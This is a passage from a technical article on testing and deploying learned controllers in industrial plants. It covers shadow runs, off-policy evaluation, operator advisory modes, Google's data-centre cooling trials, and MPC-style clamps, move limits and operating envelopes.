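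The theorem holds only close to the intended path, and only if a stabilising baseline controller stays in place so that deviations die away. The tank has no such baseline once the learned controller takes over, so deviations persist in full, $\Phi$ equals 1 and the formula has no finite value. Lippi also argues that any shift must worsen performance, but this assumes that the incumbent already holds the system at its cheapest operating point. Engineers at many plants want a learned controller because the incumbent does not do this.

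Lippi tested the idea on a simulated oscillator that stands in for an exoskeleton joint:

$$x_{k+1} = 1.05x_k + 0.15x_k^3 + u_k + w_k$$

Lippi first used a PD controller (a PID controller without the integral part) to make the joint follow a small wave with an amplitude of 0.3, and trained a small network on 150 samples from that run. At this amplitude the cubic term is only about 0.004, so the network could hardly learn it. Lippi then froze the network, kept the PD controller running beside it and commanded the joint to follow a much larger wave. The system diverged in 64 of 100 runs.

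In the 36 stable runs, the frozen network still did better than the PD controller alone, with a mean squared tracking error of 0.12 against 0.20, but that average excludes the runs in which the network did the most harm. An operator who saw only a few good runs might well conclude that the network was an improvement. When Lippi let the network keep learning, with a cap on each update, the error fell to 0.004. With a fast learning rate and no cap, it rose to 19.3, so online learning can also make tracking much worse.

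The larger wave would have taken the joint into unfamiliar states whatever the network did, so the 64% figure does not isolate the action error. The failures reflect both the new task and the network's influence on its own inputs. Repeating the test with the original small wave would have separated these two effects. The experiment still shows that a stabilising baseline is not enough by itself to prevent divergence, since the PD controller was running in every run that diverged.

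### Estimating results from another controller's log

Statisticians have a more direct way to use old data. Off-policy evaluation estimates the results of a new policy from data that another policy produced, usually by giving some records more weight than others. *Breaking Determinism* (2025), which deals with online advertising, gives the standard weight for an action $a$ in a situation $s$:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

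Suppose that in some set of conditions the operators raise the steam 20% of the time and hold it 80% of the time, while the learned controller would raise it 60% of the time and hold it 40% of the time. Each record of a raise then counts three times and each record of a hold counts half. The weighted average estimates what the learned controller would have achieved, without letting it act. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) states that, for this estimate to be unbiased, the old policy must have some chance of taking every action that the new one might take.

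A PID loop or an MPC system does not meet that condition, because it always takes the same action for the same inputs. Where the learned controller would act differently, the denominator is zero and the log contains no example to reweight. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) makes the same point about any action that the old policy never chose. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that existing estimators fail drastically when the old policy has no randomness.

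Human operators are less consistent than a PID loop, but this helps less than it appears to because they often vary their actions for reasons that the log does not record, such as a leaking heat exchanger. If they raised the steam mainly on days with a leak, the weighted average will count the leak's effects as effects of the extra steam.

Even with a varied incumbent, the method breaks down over long sequences. To evaluate a whole run, the engineer must multiply the weights of all its steps, as *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) sets out:

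$$W = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Suppose the incumbent has a 90% chance at each step of doing what the learned controller would do. The chance that they agree for 100 steps in a row is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003. With one action every three minutes, 100 steps take five hours, so we would expect about one matching run in 21 years of records. That run would get a weight of about 38,000, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on it.

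Researchers call this the curse of horizon. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the number of recorded runs needed can grow exponentially with their length. Some newer methods weight each step separately, or compare how often the two policies visit each state. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) finds that these methods do not always reduce the variance, but identifies conditions under which they avoid exponential growth. None of these methods helps with states that the incumbent never reached. The incumbent keeps the tank below 7.5, so reweighting its log cannot show what happens at 9.

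### A prosthetic leg and driving software

The clearest direct comparison comes from outside the process industries. *End-to-End Control of a Powered Knee-Ankle Prosthesis Towards Unified, Tuning-Free Assistance* (Shim, Nuesslein and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that controls a motorised leg and was trained on data from 18 people with above-knee amputations. Four people, three of them able-bodied and wearing an adapter, first walked on the leg at a fixed speed under a conventional controller. The researchers fed the recorded sensor signals to the network, much as in a shadow run. The participants then walked at the same speed with the network in control.

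The table compares the network with the conventional controller in both conditions. An $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect match.

| Signal | $R^2$ on recorded signals | $R^2$ in closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Ankle torque | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Ankle angle | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Knee angle | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Knee torque | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The ankle matched almost perfectly on recorded signals but drifted in use. Shim and colleagues attribute the drift to small early deviations that fed back into the network as inputs and grew. The knee torque was wrong in both conditions, so the offline test caught that problem. The knee angle was right in both, which suggests that normal variation between walks explains little of the ankle's drift.

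The figures measure how closely the network matched the old controller, not how well people walked, and all four participants did walk on the leg. Part of the drift may also come from the wearers, because people adjust their gait to an unfamiliar ankle. That adjustment is still a closed-loop effect, which the recorded signals could not have contained.

Research on automated driving offers more systems to compare, although its closed-loop tests usually run in a simulator. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published scores for driving programs tested both open-loop and closed-loop. The traditional open-loop score is the distance between the program's planned path and a reference path, which is similar to action disagreement in a plant. Across seven programs, its rank correlation with the closed-loop driving score was −0.36, where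 −1 would be ideal because a smaller distance is better. With so few programs, this correlation could easily be chance ($p = 0.43$). The program with the smallest distance had the second-worst driving score.

Wang and colleagues also cite a case similar to that of the tank. A simple network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration matched the best open-loop scores of its time, although it had no information about the road.

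A newer open-loop score matched the driving score much more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight programs. It checks whether the car would hit anything, leave the road or make too little progress if it followed the program's plan for the next four seconds. This result is encouraging for shadow mode because it suggests that engineers learn more by predicting the consequences of a proposal than by measuring how much it differs from the operator's action.

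The newer score still put some programs in the wrong order. SafeDrive, which had the best results for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, came third in the open-loop ranking and fifth in the closed-loop one. Its caution barely lowered its score in a four-second test, but over a whole route it led to penalties for driving too slowly. Wang and colleagues suggest a "snowball effect", in which a slightly slow car misses a green light, waits through the red one, falls further behind and runs out of time. They also point out that the recorded traffic in the open-loop test does not react. A car that cuts in front of another appears safe because the other car keeps to its recorded path. A shadow run has the same weakness wherever operators or neighbouring units would respond to the learned controller's moves.

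Eight programs is a small sample, the programs differ in design and sensors, and repeated closed-loop runs of the same program can differ by about 5 points out of 100. Wang and colleagues cite work at the robotaxi company Waymo that found a regular relationship between open-loop error and closed-loop failures within one family of models, but not across families. Shadow scores may therefore be more useful for comparing two versions of the same controller than for judging a new kind. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends that researchers support any strong claim with at least one test on real logs and one closed-loop test in which the surroundings react.

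### Recovering part of what is missing

Engineers can add three kinds of test to a shadow run: simulation, small probing moves and short closed-loop trials.

A simulator can test a controller in closed loop without affecting the plant, as in CERN's last test before going live. Within ten steps, a simulated tank with the right equation would expose the flaw in the controller that repeats the last outflow. But the test is valid only if the simulator is accurate in every state the learned controller reaches, including those missing from the incumbent's records. At one heating network, the gains predicted in simulation did not appear in operation.

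Small probing moves provide information that normal operation doesn't. In the tank, someone could raise the outflow from 1.0 to 1.1 for one step while the inflow is 1. The real level would fall to 4.9, but the model with $b = 0$ predicts 5.0 and the model with $b = 1$ predicts 5.1. This one move would rule out both models, provided the inflow stays steady and the sensor can detect a change of 0.1.

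Kuntz, Downs and colleagues (2023) did something similar at an Eastman Chemical reactor in Tennessee, as they report in *An industrial case study on the combined identification and offset-free control*. An MPC system had run the reactor for decades, using a model that wrongly predicted that the temperature would reach certain setpoints. With the MPC still in control, the engineers changed its setpoints in eight pulses of about 30 minutes, with 30 minutes of rest between them. They had checked against past data that the pulses would not harm production. They then fitted a new model and compared it with the old one in closed loop, testing each on a separate day. A measure of tracking error, based mainly on the squared temperature error, was 38% lower with the new model. Conditions may have differed between the two days, but the new model also reached temperatures that the old one had missed.

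The loop can stay closed during probing, even though feedback causes the bias, because the test signal is independent of the disturbances and so breaks the link between them and the valve. Goodwin and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of linear systems with a limit on how much the output may vary, the best experiment is always closed-loop. Feedback suppresses the disturbances, which leaves more of the permitted variation for the test signal.

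Probing relies on the plant responding to larger moves as it does to small ones. This is a reasonable assumption for a flow loop, but doubtful for a reactor near the point where its reaction runs away. Larger or more random moves would provide more information but carry more risk. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that if nothing is known about the new policy, choosing among all actions with equal probability is the best way to collect data. However, this can select undesirable actions, which in a plant could include fully closing a cooling valve.

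A short closed-loop trial is the only one of these tests in which the learned controller's actions change the real plant. It needs no model, but it must last long enough and include a disturbance to reveal a fault. If the inflow to the tank stays at 1, the controller that repeats the last outflow holds the level at exactly 5 throughout the trial. If the inflow rises to 1.5 and the trial ends two steps later, the level is 6.0, compared with 5.9 under the incumbent, and an engineer could easily mistake the difference for noise. After five steps the gap is 0.8, which is large enough to make the fault clear.

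Engineers can therefore base the length of a trial on how quickly the process responds, and can create a disturbance rather than wait for one. However, a deliberate disturbance tests the controller only against events that somebody thought of, and the engineers have to keep it small enough that the operators could recover if the controller did nothing. Engineers can also borrow from DAgger by asking the operators after the trial what they would have done in the states the controller reached.

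## Advice to operators and operator-approved setpoints

In advisory mode, a learned controller's proposals can change the plant for the first time, but only when an operator agrees with them. Engineers can therefore measure how the plant responds to some of the proposals, which they cannot do in a shadow run. These measurements are hard to interpret because the operators choose which proposals to apply.

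In the simpler form of advice, the operator types the recommended value into the control system, so the software needs no permission to write to the plant. With operator-approved setpoints, the software writes the value once the operator accepts it. This saves typing but makes it easy to accept a change without thinking.

The German chemical company Evonik Oxeno uses the simpler form. Its COMPAS system, in use at Marl and Antwerp, advises operators who separate 1-butene from a mixture of very similar hydrocarbons. As a precaution, operators of such plants often purify the product more than its specification requires, which uses extra energy. The engineers simulated more than a million operating states with a physical model checked against plant data, then trained AI models to reproduce the results. The simulation can take hours, while the trained models produce a recommendation within seconds.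 The trained models also cover states missing from the plant's records.

In November 2026, Evonik reported that steam use per unit of product had fallen by about 6% in the first applications, and CO₂ emissions by more than 8.8%. The team expects eventual savings of 9–18%. Steam use also depends on the feed and the plant's load, so the advice may not account for the whole 6%. Because the operators made every decision, the reduction reflects both the software's advice and their use of it.

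Honeywell's APC Operator Assistant applies changes once the operator approves them. It works with an advanced process control (APC) system, typically MPC. When the controller runs into a limit, the assistant lists five possible corrections, ranked by their calculated effect on the controller's overall objective. Control Global's *AI reduces time-to-value in advanced process control* gives an example from a Honeywell presentation in June 2026. The assistant suggests raising the limit on a column's reflux (condensed liquid returned to the top) to 250. The operator changes this to 240 and presses accept, and the software loads the new limit into the running controller.

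Approving a limit gives the controller more freedom than approving a single move. Once an operator approves a reflux limit of 240, the controller can raise reflux as far as 240 whenever its calculation favours doing so, so one approval may authorise hundreds of later moves.

### One recommendation, step by step

Suppose an operator is again holding the steam to a distillation column at 15 tonnes an hour. At 10:00 the software reads the live measurements, predicts the purity and energy use for a range of steam flows, and discards the flows that would break a limit. It finds that 14.2 tonnes an hour would be enough.

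Some systems offer several options. AVA, an advisory tool from the software company AspenTech, takes a snapshot of the controller's current state and simulates changes to one variable after another. In a demonstration described by Chemical Processing, a crude oil unit was running below its target of 25,000 barrels a day, and AVA ranked the simulated changes by how close each brought the unit to that target.

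The display should show the present and proposed steam flows, the expected saving and the limit that prevents a lower flow. It should also show when the advice expires, because the proposed 14.2 tonnes was calculated for the feed at 10:00.

The operator then has to work out why the column could run on less steam. If the purity analyser has started to read too high, the software will recommend less steam, and following that advice will put the product off specification. Ashcraft, the Dow engineer, worries about operators who don't look for the cause. An underperforming unit might have a restricted heat exchanger, an instrument that is beginning to plug or a different feed, and the same correction can have different downstream effects in each case. Dow has tested AVA on a couple of controllers with mixed results and has not given it to operators, because it costs too much for the value it currently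 adds.

If the operator agrees, she may enter 14.2 straight away or try 14.6 first. If the software writes the value itself, it should recheck that the steam flow is still 15 when she accepts, since a colleague may have changed it.

If she refuses, the log might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Calculated | 10:00, steam from 15.0 to 14.2 tonnes an hour |
| Displayed | 10:01 |
| Conditions | Feed rate, feed composition, product grade, active alarms |
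| Decision | Refused at 10:09 |
| Reason | Leaking heat exchanger; wetter feed on its way |
| Steam flow in force afterwards | 15.0 |
| Result | Purity and steam use over the next two hours |

In advisory mode, the operator can record such reasons at once, whereas in a shadow run engineers hear them only after the shift. The log should also distinguish a refusal from advice that nobody had time to read. The steam stays at 15 in both cases, but only a refusal gives information about the quality of the advice.

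### What operators' choices do to the evidence

Operators have more time for advice when the plant is calm, which makes the advice look better than it is. Suppose the advice has no effect, and the column uses 10 tonnes of steam an hour in calm periods and 14 in disturbed ones, spending half its time in each. If operators follow the advice 80% of the time in calm periods and 20% in disturbed ones, steam use will average 10.8 tonnes an hour when they follow it and 13.2 when they don't.

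Average steam use when operators follow the advice is $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 14 = 10.8$ tonnes. When they don't, it is $0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 14 = 13.2$ tonnes. An engineer who compared the two averages would report an 18% saving even though the advice saves nothing. The bias can also go the other way if operators mostly turn to the advice when they are in trouble.

Operators who follow advice late carry out a different policy from the one the software calculated. The table uses the tank from the previous section, with the controller that sets the outflow to $L - 4$ and the same rise in inflow from 1 to 1.5. It shows what happens if an operator enters each recommendation one step late, or enters it on time but makes only half the recommended change.

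| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, advice followed at once | 5.00 | 5.50 | 5.50 | 5.50 | 5.50 | 5.50 | 5.50 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| Level, one step late | 5.00 | 5.50 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 5.50 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.50 | 6.00 |
| Level, half of each change | 5.00 | 5.50 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.63 | 5.50 | 5.44 | 5.44 | 5.47 |

With a delay of one step, the level swings between 5 and 6 forever. With two steps, the swings would grow until the tank overflowed or ran dry. The delay causes this fault, but an engineer might well blame the controller, even though every recommendation was right when the software calculated it.

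Half-followed advice can instead hide a fault in the controller. A controller that reacted two and a half times as strongly to the level would be unstable on its own, because each deviation would be one and a half times as large as the last and in the opposite direction. If an operator made only half of each recommended change, the level would settle during the advisory stage, and the swings would begin when the plant closed the loop.

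Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, analyse what happens when people follow only some of the advice. They write the policy that actually runs as a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{eff}} = \theta\,\pi_{\text{alg}} + (1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{alg}}$ is the recommended policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is what people did before, and $\theta$ is the share of the time they follow the recommendation. Following the recommendation only part of the time can give worse results than either policy alone.

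Their example has two steps. On a column, the first might be to lower the pressure, which saves a little energy, and the second to adjust the reflux to suit the lower pressure. An operator who takes the first step and then goes back to her usual reflux ends up worse off than if she had done nothing, because her usual reflux was right only for the old pressure. If each step into the future counts half as much as the one before, the total return is

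$$R(\theta) = 0.5 + \theta(\theta - 0.95)$$

The old practice, without advice, scores 0.5. Advice scores 0.55 if operators always follow it and 0.275 if they follow it half the time. They would have to follow it more than 95% of the time to score higher than the old practice.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also give a version in which people know a better second step than the algorithm does. Following the advice half the time then scores 0.775, which beats both policies. These constructed examples don't show how often either case occurs in a plant, but they do show that a controller's quality can't be inferred from the combined result.

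Acceptance rates are hard to interpret. A high rate may mean that the advice is good, that operators trust it, or that they click without reading, and a low rate may only mean that they are busy. Most measured rates come from outside the process industries. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants at a car-parts retailer overrode 71% of a program's recommendations and reduced profitability by 5.8%. The overrides did help with growth-stage products, possibly because the program had little sales history for them. Similar figures for refineries, mines, power stations and waterworks are scarce, so nobody knows what acceptance rate is normal for setpoint advice.

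A low acceptance rate can also persist because an operator who always refuses to reduce the steam never finds out whether the column would have run acceptably with less. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe theoretical work by de Véricourt and Gurkan on this "verification bias", in which a rational person who sees results only after acting may keep overruling an accurate machine indefinitely.

Some researchers adapt the advice to the person. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) presents an algorithm that learns how often someone follows its recommendations and adjusts them accordingly. In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) let the software withhold advice except at critical moments. Fewer interruptions would help in a control room. But if the plant intends to close the loop later, advice adjusted for operators who don't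 always follow it is a poor test of the controller, since the best policy may be quite different when every action is carried out.

### Measuring what the advice achieves

The simplest remedy for selective compliance is to switch the advice on for some periods and off for others, then compare all of the "on" periods with all of the "off" periods, whether or not operators followed the advice. In the steam example, both would average 12 tonnes, and the false saving would disappear. This comparison measures the effect of offering advice to these operators, which is what a plant needs to know if it plans to stay in advisory mode.

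In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a controller that acted directly, but their test design would also suit one that advises operators. They compared the controller with rule-based control at two cooling plants, switching between them daily. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on every day of the week within a fortnight. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each switch so that one controller's effects would not be counted in the other's results. They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers within each group, and weighted each group by the time spent in it.

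Two hours may be too short for a chemical plant where material takes a day to pass through. Operators also remember advice after it is switched off. If they have learned from it to run the column on less steam, they will probably do so on the "off" days too, and the comparison will understate the advice's benefit. Comparing the "off" days with records from before the trial can reveal this, if the feed and equipment have not changed much.

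To learn about the controller itself, engineers need to know how much of each recommendation reached the plant:

$$f = \frac{\text{applied value} - \text{old value}}{\text{recommended value} - \text{old value}}$$

In Honeywell's example, the operator set the reflux limit to 240 instead of the recommended 250. If the limit started at 230, she followed half of the recommendation, and a log that recorded only "accepted" would overstate her agreement. If the log also records the size and time of each change, engineers can examine the recommendations that operators carried out promptly and in full, grouped by plant condition. Operators' unrecorded reasons for following or changing a recommendation can still bias this analysis, as they do in off-policy evaluation.

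### Google's data centres

Google went from advice to closed-loop control at its data centres, whose pumps, chillers and cooling towers pose many of the same problems as a process plant. Google's *Better data centers through machine learning* traces the work to a side project by Jim Gao, an engineer on the data-centre team. The usual measure of efficiency is power usage effectiveness:

$$\text{PUE} = \frac{\text{total energy used by the building}}{\text{energy used by the computing equipment}}$$

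A PUE of 1.12 means that cooling and other overheads add 12% to the energy that the computing equipment uses.

*DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a recommendation system built by Google and DeepMind. The developers trained one group of neural networks on historical sensor data to predict average future power usage effectiveness (PUE). Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not break an operating limit. Operators reviewed the recommendations and carried them out.

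Evans and Gao report 40% less energy for cooling and a 15% reduction in overall PUE overhead. Their announcement includes a graph of a typical test day, on which engineers switched the recommendations on and off. This is a good test, but one day's graph does not show how often they repeated it or in what weather. The announcement is also inconsistent about the saving, which it gives as both "up to" 40% and "consistently" 40%. Evans and Gao promised a publication about the method, but two years later Electronics Cooling (2018) noted that much of the data was still unpublished. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* mentions later criticism that the claim lacked peer review and could not be reproduced.

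The operators liked some of what they learned from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But they said carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system built in response. Every five minutes, the new system reads thousands of sensors, predicts the effects of many combinations of actions and chooses the one that should use the least energy within the limits. It sends those actions to the data centre, where they take effect without an operator's approval.

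Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. The software rejects low-confidence actions and checks the rest against the operators' limits. The local control system then checks them against its own limits. While running, the software constantly communicates with the site and monitors for violations. If it breaks a limit, control passes automatically to a neutral state, smoothly to avoid sudden changes. The old rules remain available as a backup, and operators can take over at any time.

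Google also restricted the system to a narrower operating range than it might have used, accepting smaller savings for safety. Energy use per unit of cooling improved on the historical baseline by 12% at launch and by about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to learning from more data. The weather may have helped, because nine months include several seasons and one operator praised the system for using winter conditions to make colder water. The published graph compares the system with past performance, not with the old rules running in the same weather.

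The fullest technical account since then is by Luo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane. It covers other sites, but the core algorithm is similar to the one used in the data centres. In three-month trials, the algorithm saved 9% at a university campus and 13% at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The engineers had tuned the rule-based control beforehand, which made it harder to beat. Savings again grew over time, which Luo and colleagues suggest may be due to more data, software fixes or autumn weather. They found larger savings in cooler weather, which supports the suspicion about the earlier graph.

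These savings are much smaller than 40%, but that does not show the original figure was wrong, because the sites and methods differ too much. The evidence for these savings is also stronger, because the two controllers alternated and the researchers accounted for weather and load.

Researchers still disagree about what Google's data centres demonstrate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the two building trials as reinforcement learning but not the data centres, because they have no public primary source. The similarity that Luo and colleagues report is a good reason to think that the data centres also used reinforcement learning, but their remark is brief and does not describe the system. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls the 2016 result the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that such figures are not always comparable and may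 be a poor guide to savings at another site. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds more generally that evidence from deployment lags behind the algorithms.

### Whether advice is the safe stage

An operator's ability to stop a bad recommendation is a fair reason to treat advice as safe if the process is slow, the recommendations are few and the operator knows things that the software does not. It is a much weaker reason at the pace of Google's system. The controller in the building trials could change 12 settings every five minutes, so an operator reviewing its proposals would face up to 1,152 values in an eight-hour shift.

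An operator in that position can fall behind, so that the plant runs on late advice, like the tank that swings between 5 and 6. She can also accept all the advice, which effectively puts the plant in closed-loop control. This may be more dangerous than real closed-loop control with tight limits, because engineers who count on the operator to catch mistakes have less reason to build automatic checks. Operators also tend to pay less attention when a system is usually right.

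Engineers can test whether operators check recommended changes by timing their decisions. If operators accept most changes within two seconds, they are probably not checking them. A stronger test is to use a training simulator to show operators some recommendations they should refuse, and count how many they accept.

Another weakness is that operators are likely to ignore advice during upsets. Jaideep Bhattacharya, the Honeywell manager who gave the June presentation, says that overwhelmed operators often switch existing controllers to manual. A long advisory stage may therefore produce hundreds of hours of evidence about calm operation and almost none about disturbances. This applies to the six months in which operators at ENEOS Materials reviewed advice before the company closed the loop, unless they handled serious upsets with the controller's help during that time.

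Operators' refusals may be the best reason to have an advisory stage. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily tell whether a particular situation broke a rule, but struggled to write down all their rules in advance. The controller ended up with 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements, and the limits on its actions sometimes conflicted so that no action was allowed. When an operator refuses a recommended 14.2 tonnes of steam and explains why, engineers learn one of these unwritten rules before the controller can break it, and they can add it to the limits for closed-loop control.

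## Move limits, clamps and operating envelopes

Nobody approves a learned controller's individual moves in closed loop, so its limits have to work for moves that nobody has seen. Engineers who install model predictive control (MPC) have dealt with this for decades, and their methods are a good starting point.

### How engineers commission MPC

The textbook chapter *Model Predictive Control* describes a rollout that starts with plant tests. Engineers typically step each input 8 to 15 times and fit a model to the responses. They then run the new controller in "prediction mode", a form of shadow mode, and compare its predictions with the measurements. Once the predictions are good enough, they check that the calculated moves look reasonable before letting the controller write setpoints. Commissioning can take longer than the plant tests, which often last days or weeks.

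Siemens' *Configuration of the MPC10x10 for Tennessee Eastman Benchmark Process* (2014) describes the first switch to automatic on a simulated chemical plant. With the inputs held constant, the predictions should start at the current measurements and level off where the measurements later settle. A very cautious engineer can then temporarily limit the inputs to a narrow band around their present values. After the switch, the engineer waits for the plant to settle before trying setpoint changes. Siemens gives no rule for widening the band.

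Engineers can also start with fewer variables. Darby and colleagues suggest that companies with limited resources begin with several small controllers and merge them as they gain confidence. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) adds that small controllers are easier to understand, and that operators can switch one off while the others keep running.

Slow tuning is another common precaution. *Automated closed loop step testing of process units* (Harmse, 2004), a patent held by the software company AspenTech, combines it with conservative limits while a controller runs during plant tests. The system steps one input at a time, and only while every controlled variable is within safe limits.

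Darby and colleagues say that commissioning usually takes two to three weeks and that some conditions occur only at certain times of year. A learned controller probably needs longer, because many learned policies make no predictions that engineers can check first.

### Clamps and move limits

Suppose a learned controller sets the temperature of the cooling water in a reactor's jacket. The base value is 80 °C, which keeps the reactor at 95 °C. If the controller requests the value $a_t$, a clamp sends the plant

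$$u_t = \min(\max(a_t, u_{\min}), u_{\max})$$

A move limit instead restricts the change from the value now in force, $u_{t-1}$, to at most $\delta$:

$$u_t = u_{t-1} + \min(\max(a_t - u_{t-1}, -\delta), \delta)$$

To apply both, the software takes the tighter limit on each side:

$$u_t = \min(\max(a_t, \ell_t), h_t)$$

$$\ell_t = \max(u_{\min}, u_{t-1}-\delta), \qquad h_t = \min(u_{\max}, u_{t-1}+\delta)$$

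The combined formula needs an exception for when the jacket temperature starts outside the clamp range. Suppose the clamp runs from 78 to 82 °C, the move limit is 0.2 degrees a step, and an operator has left the jacket at 83 °C. The clamp then requires 82 °C or less, but the move limit requires at least 82.8 °C. Returning to the range at the move limit avoids a sudden jump.

With a clamp of 2 degrees either side of the base value and a move limit of 0.2 degrees a minute, the setpoint can go from the base value to either limit in 10 minutes. Suppose the process gain is 1.5, so each degree of change in the jacket eventually changes the reactor temperature by 1.5 degrees. The gain can exceed 1 because a warmer reaction releases more heat. If the setpoint stays at the upper limit, the reactor eventually warms by 3 degrees. The table is based on a time constant of 20 minutes for the reactor's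 response.

| Minutes | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in jacket setpoint (°C) | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Rise in reactor temperature (°C) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

When the setpoint reaches the edge, the reactor has warmed by only about a fifth of its eventual rise. If an operator immediately puts the setpoint back to 80 °C, the reactor starts to cool. If the software also applies the controller's move limit to the operator's correction, the reactor keeps warming for almost seven more minutes, to a rise of 1.0 degree. Operators therefore need to be able to change the setpoint faster than the controller can.

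Units can also cause mistakes. Siemens' software takes move limits in units per second, so a limit of 0.2 degrees a minute must be entered as 0.0033. A display with the default two decimal places would show this as 0.00. An engineer who typed 0.2 by mistake would let the setpoint reach the edge in 10 seconds.

### Move suppression is a penalty

MPC engineers also slow a controller with move suppression, which adds a cost for movement to the controller's objective. For a single move $\Delta u$, with process gain $K$ and temperature error $e$, the controller minimises

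$$J = (e - K\Delta u)^2 + \lambda(\Delta u)^2$$

and the best move is

$$\Delta u = \frac{K e}{K^2 + \lambda}$$

With a gain of 1.5 and no penalty, an error of 1.5 degrees leads to a move of 1 degree. Setting $\lambda$ to 2.25 halves the move. But if a faulty sensor shows the reactor 30 degrees too cold, the same penalty still allows a move of 10 degrees, whereas the clamp would stop the setpoint at 2 degrees above its base value. Similarly, a penalty on large moves in a learned controller's training reward encourages smooth control but does not guarantee a limit on the size of a move.

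The size of the penalty is hard to judge. In *A systematic approach to the tuning of multivariable Dynamic Matrix Control controllers*, Gous (2011) asked eight engineers to tune the same controller for a distillation plant, and their suppression factors for one variable ranged from 0.02 to 100. Gous also found that raising a variable's factor from 1 to 5 slowed it much more than raising the factor from 9 to 13, and that slowing one variable makes the controller rely more on the others.

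Too much move suppression can make a good controller look bad. In the textbook's simulation of a distillation column, raising the suppression factors from 0.1 to 10 increased the accumulated error in the bottom product by 58% and more than doubled it in the top product. Both errors were then larger than with ordinary feedback loops. Gous says engineers often respond to problems during commissioning by suppressing moves too much, which leaves the controller badly tuned.

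MPC can take hard limits into account when it plans. Siemens' controller normally optimises within them, but if that function is off, it calculates the ideal moves first and then reduces them to fit the limits. A learned policy's moves are usually reduced afterwards too, because the limits are applied outside the policy. This can upset moves that are meant to work together. Suppose the policy requests 3% more cold feed and a jacket 2 degrees warmer to offset the cooling. If the feed may change by 1% a minute and the jacket by 0.2 degrees a minute, the feed finishes its move after three minutes, when the jacket has warmed by only 0.6 degrees, so the reactor cools for a while. Including the limits in the training simulation lets the policy learn to allow for them.

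### Choosing the numbers

For the size of test moves, the textbook divides the largest acceptable change in an output by the process gain:

$$(\Delta u)_{\max} = \frac{(\Delta y)_{\max}}{|K|}$$

The same formula gives a first estimate for a clamp. Suppose the reactor's high-temperature alarm is at 100 °C, 5 degrees above normal, and ordinary disturbances use up 1.5 of those degrees, leaving 3.5. If the gain measured in tests is 1.5 but could be as high as 1.75, the clamp should be $3.5/1.75 = 2$ degrees. If the input affects several outputs, the engineer repeats the calculation for each and takes the smallest answer. According to the textbook, this is a steady-state calculation, so an output may still break its limit on the way to its final value.

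The move limit depends on how quickly operators can respond. Suppose the control system warns them at 96.5 °C, and they need 10 minutes to notice, find the cause and turn the temperature round. A setpoint that moves at rate $r$ warms this reactor by at most $Kr$ degrees a minute, so

$$r \le \frac{3.5}{1.75 \times 10} = 0.2 \text{ degrees a minute}$$

The rate must also be one that the lower-level control loops can follow. If the jacket's temperature loop could follow only 0.1 degrees a minute, that would be the limit, even if the operators could handle faster changes.

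### Operating envelopes

Clamps limit the controller's actions, while an operating envelope limits the conditions in which it may act. For the reactor, the software might check that the feed rate is between 80% and 110% of normal, that the product grade is one the engineers have tested, that the sensors agree and that the jacket's control loop is in automatic mode. Outside the envelope, control returns to the incumbent controller.

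Separate ranges can miss unusual combinations. High feed normally comes with high cooling-water flow, so high feed with low cooling flow may be new to the controller even if each value is within its range. One remedy is to measure the distance from past operation in a way that accounts for how the variables usually move together:

$$d^2 = (x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

Here $x$ is the present state, $\mu$ is the average of past states and $\Sigma$ is their covariance. A large $d$ means the combination of values is unusual, but a small $d$ doesn't prove the controller handles the state well. The measure also works poorly if the plant has several distinct ways of running. Forbes and colleagues describe how MPC engineers divide such a plant's operation into regions, each with its own model and tuning. A paper machine, for example, can have one region for each group of paper weights.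 A learned controller could have a separate envelope for each product grade.

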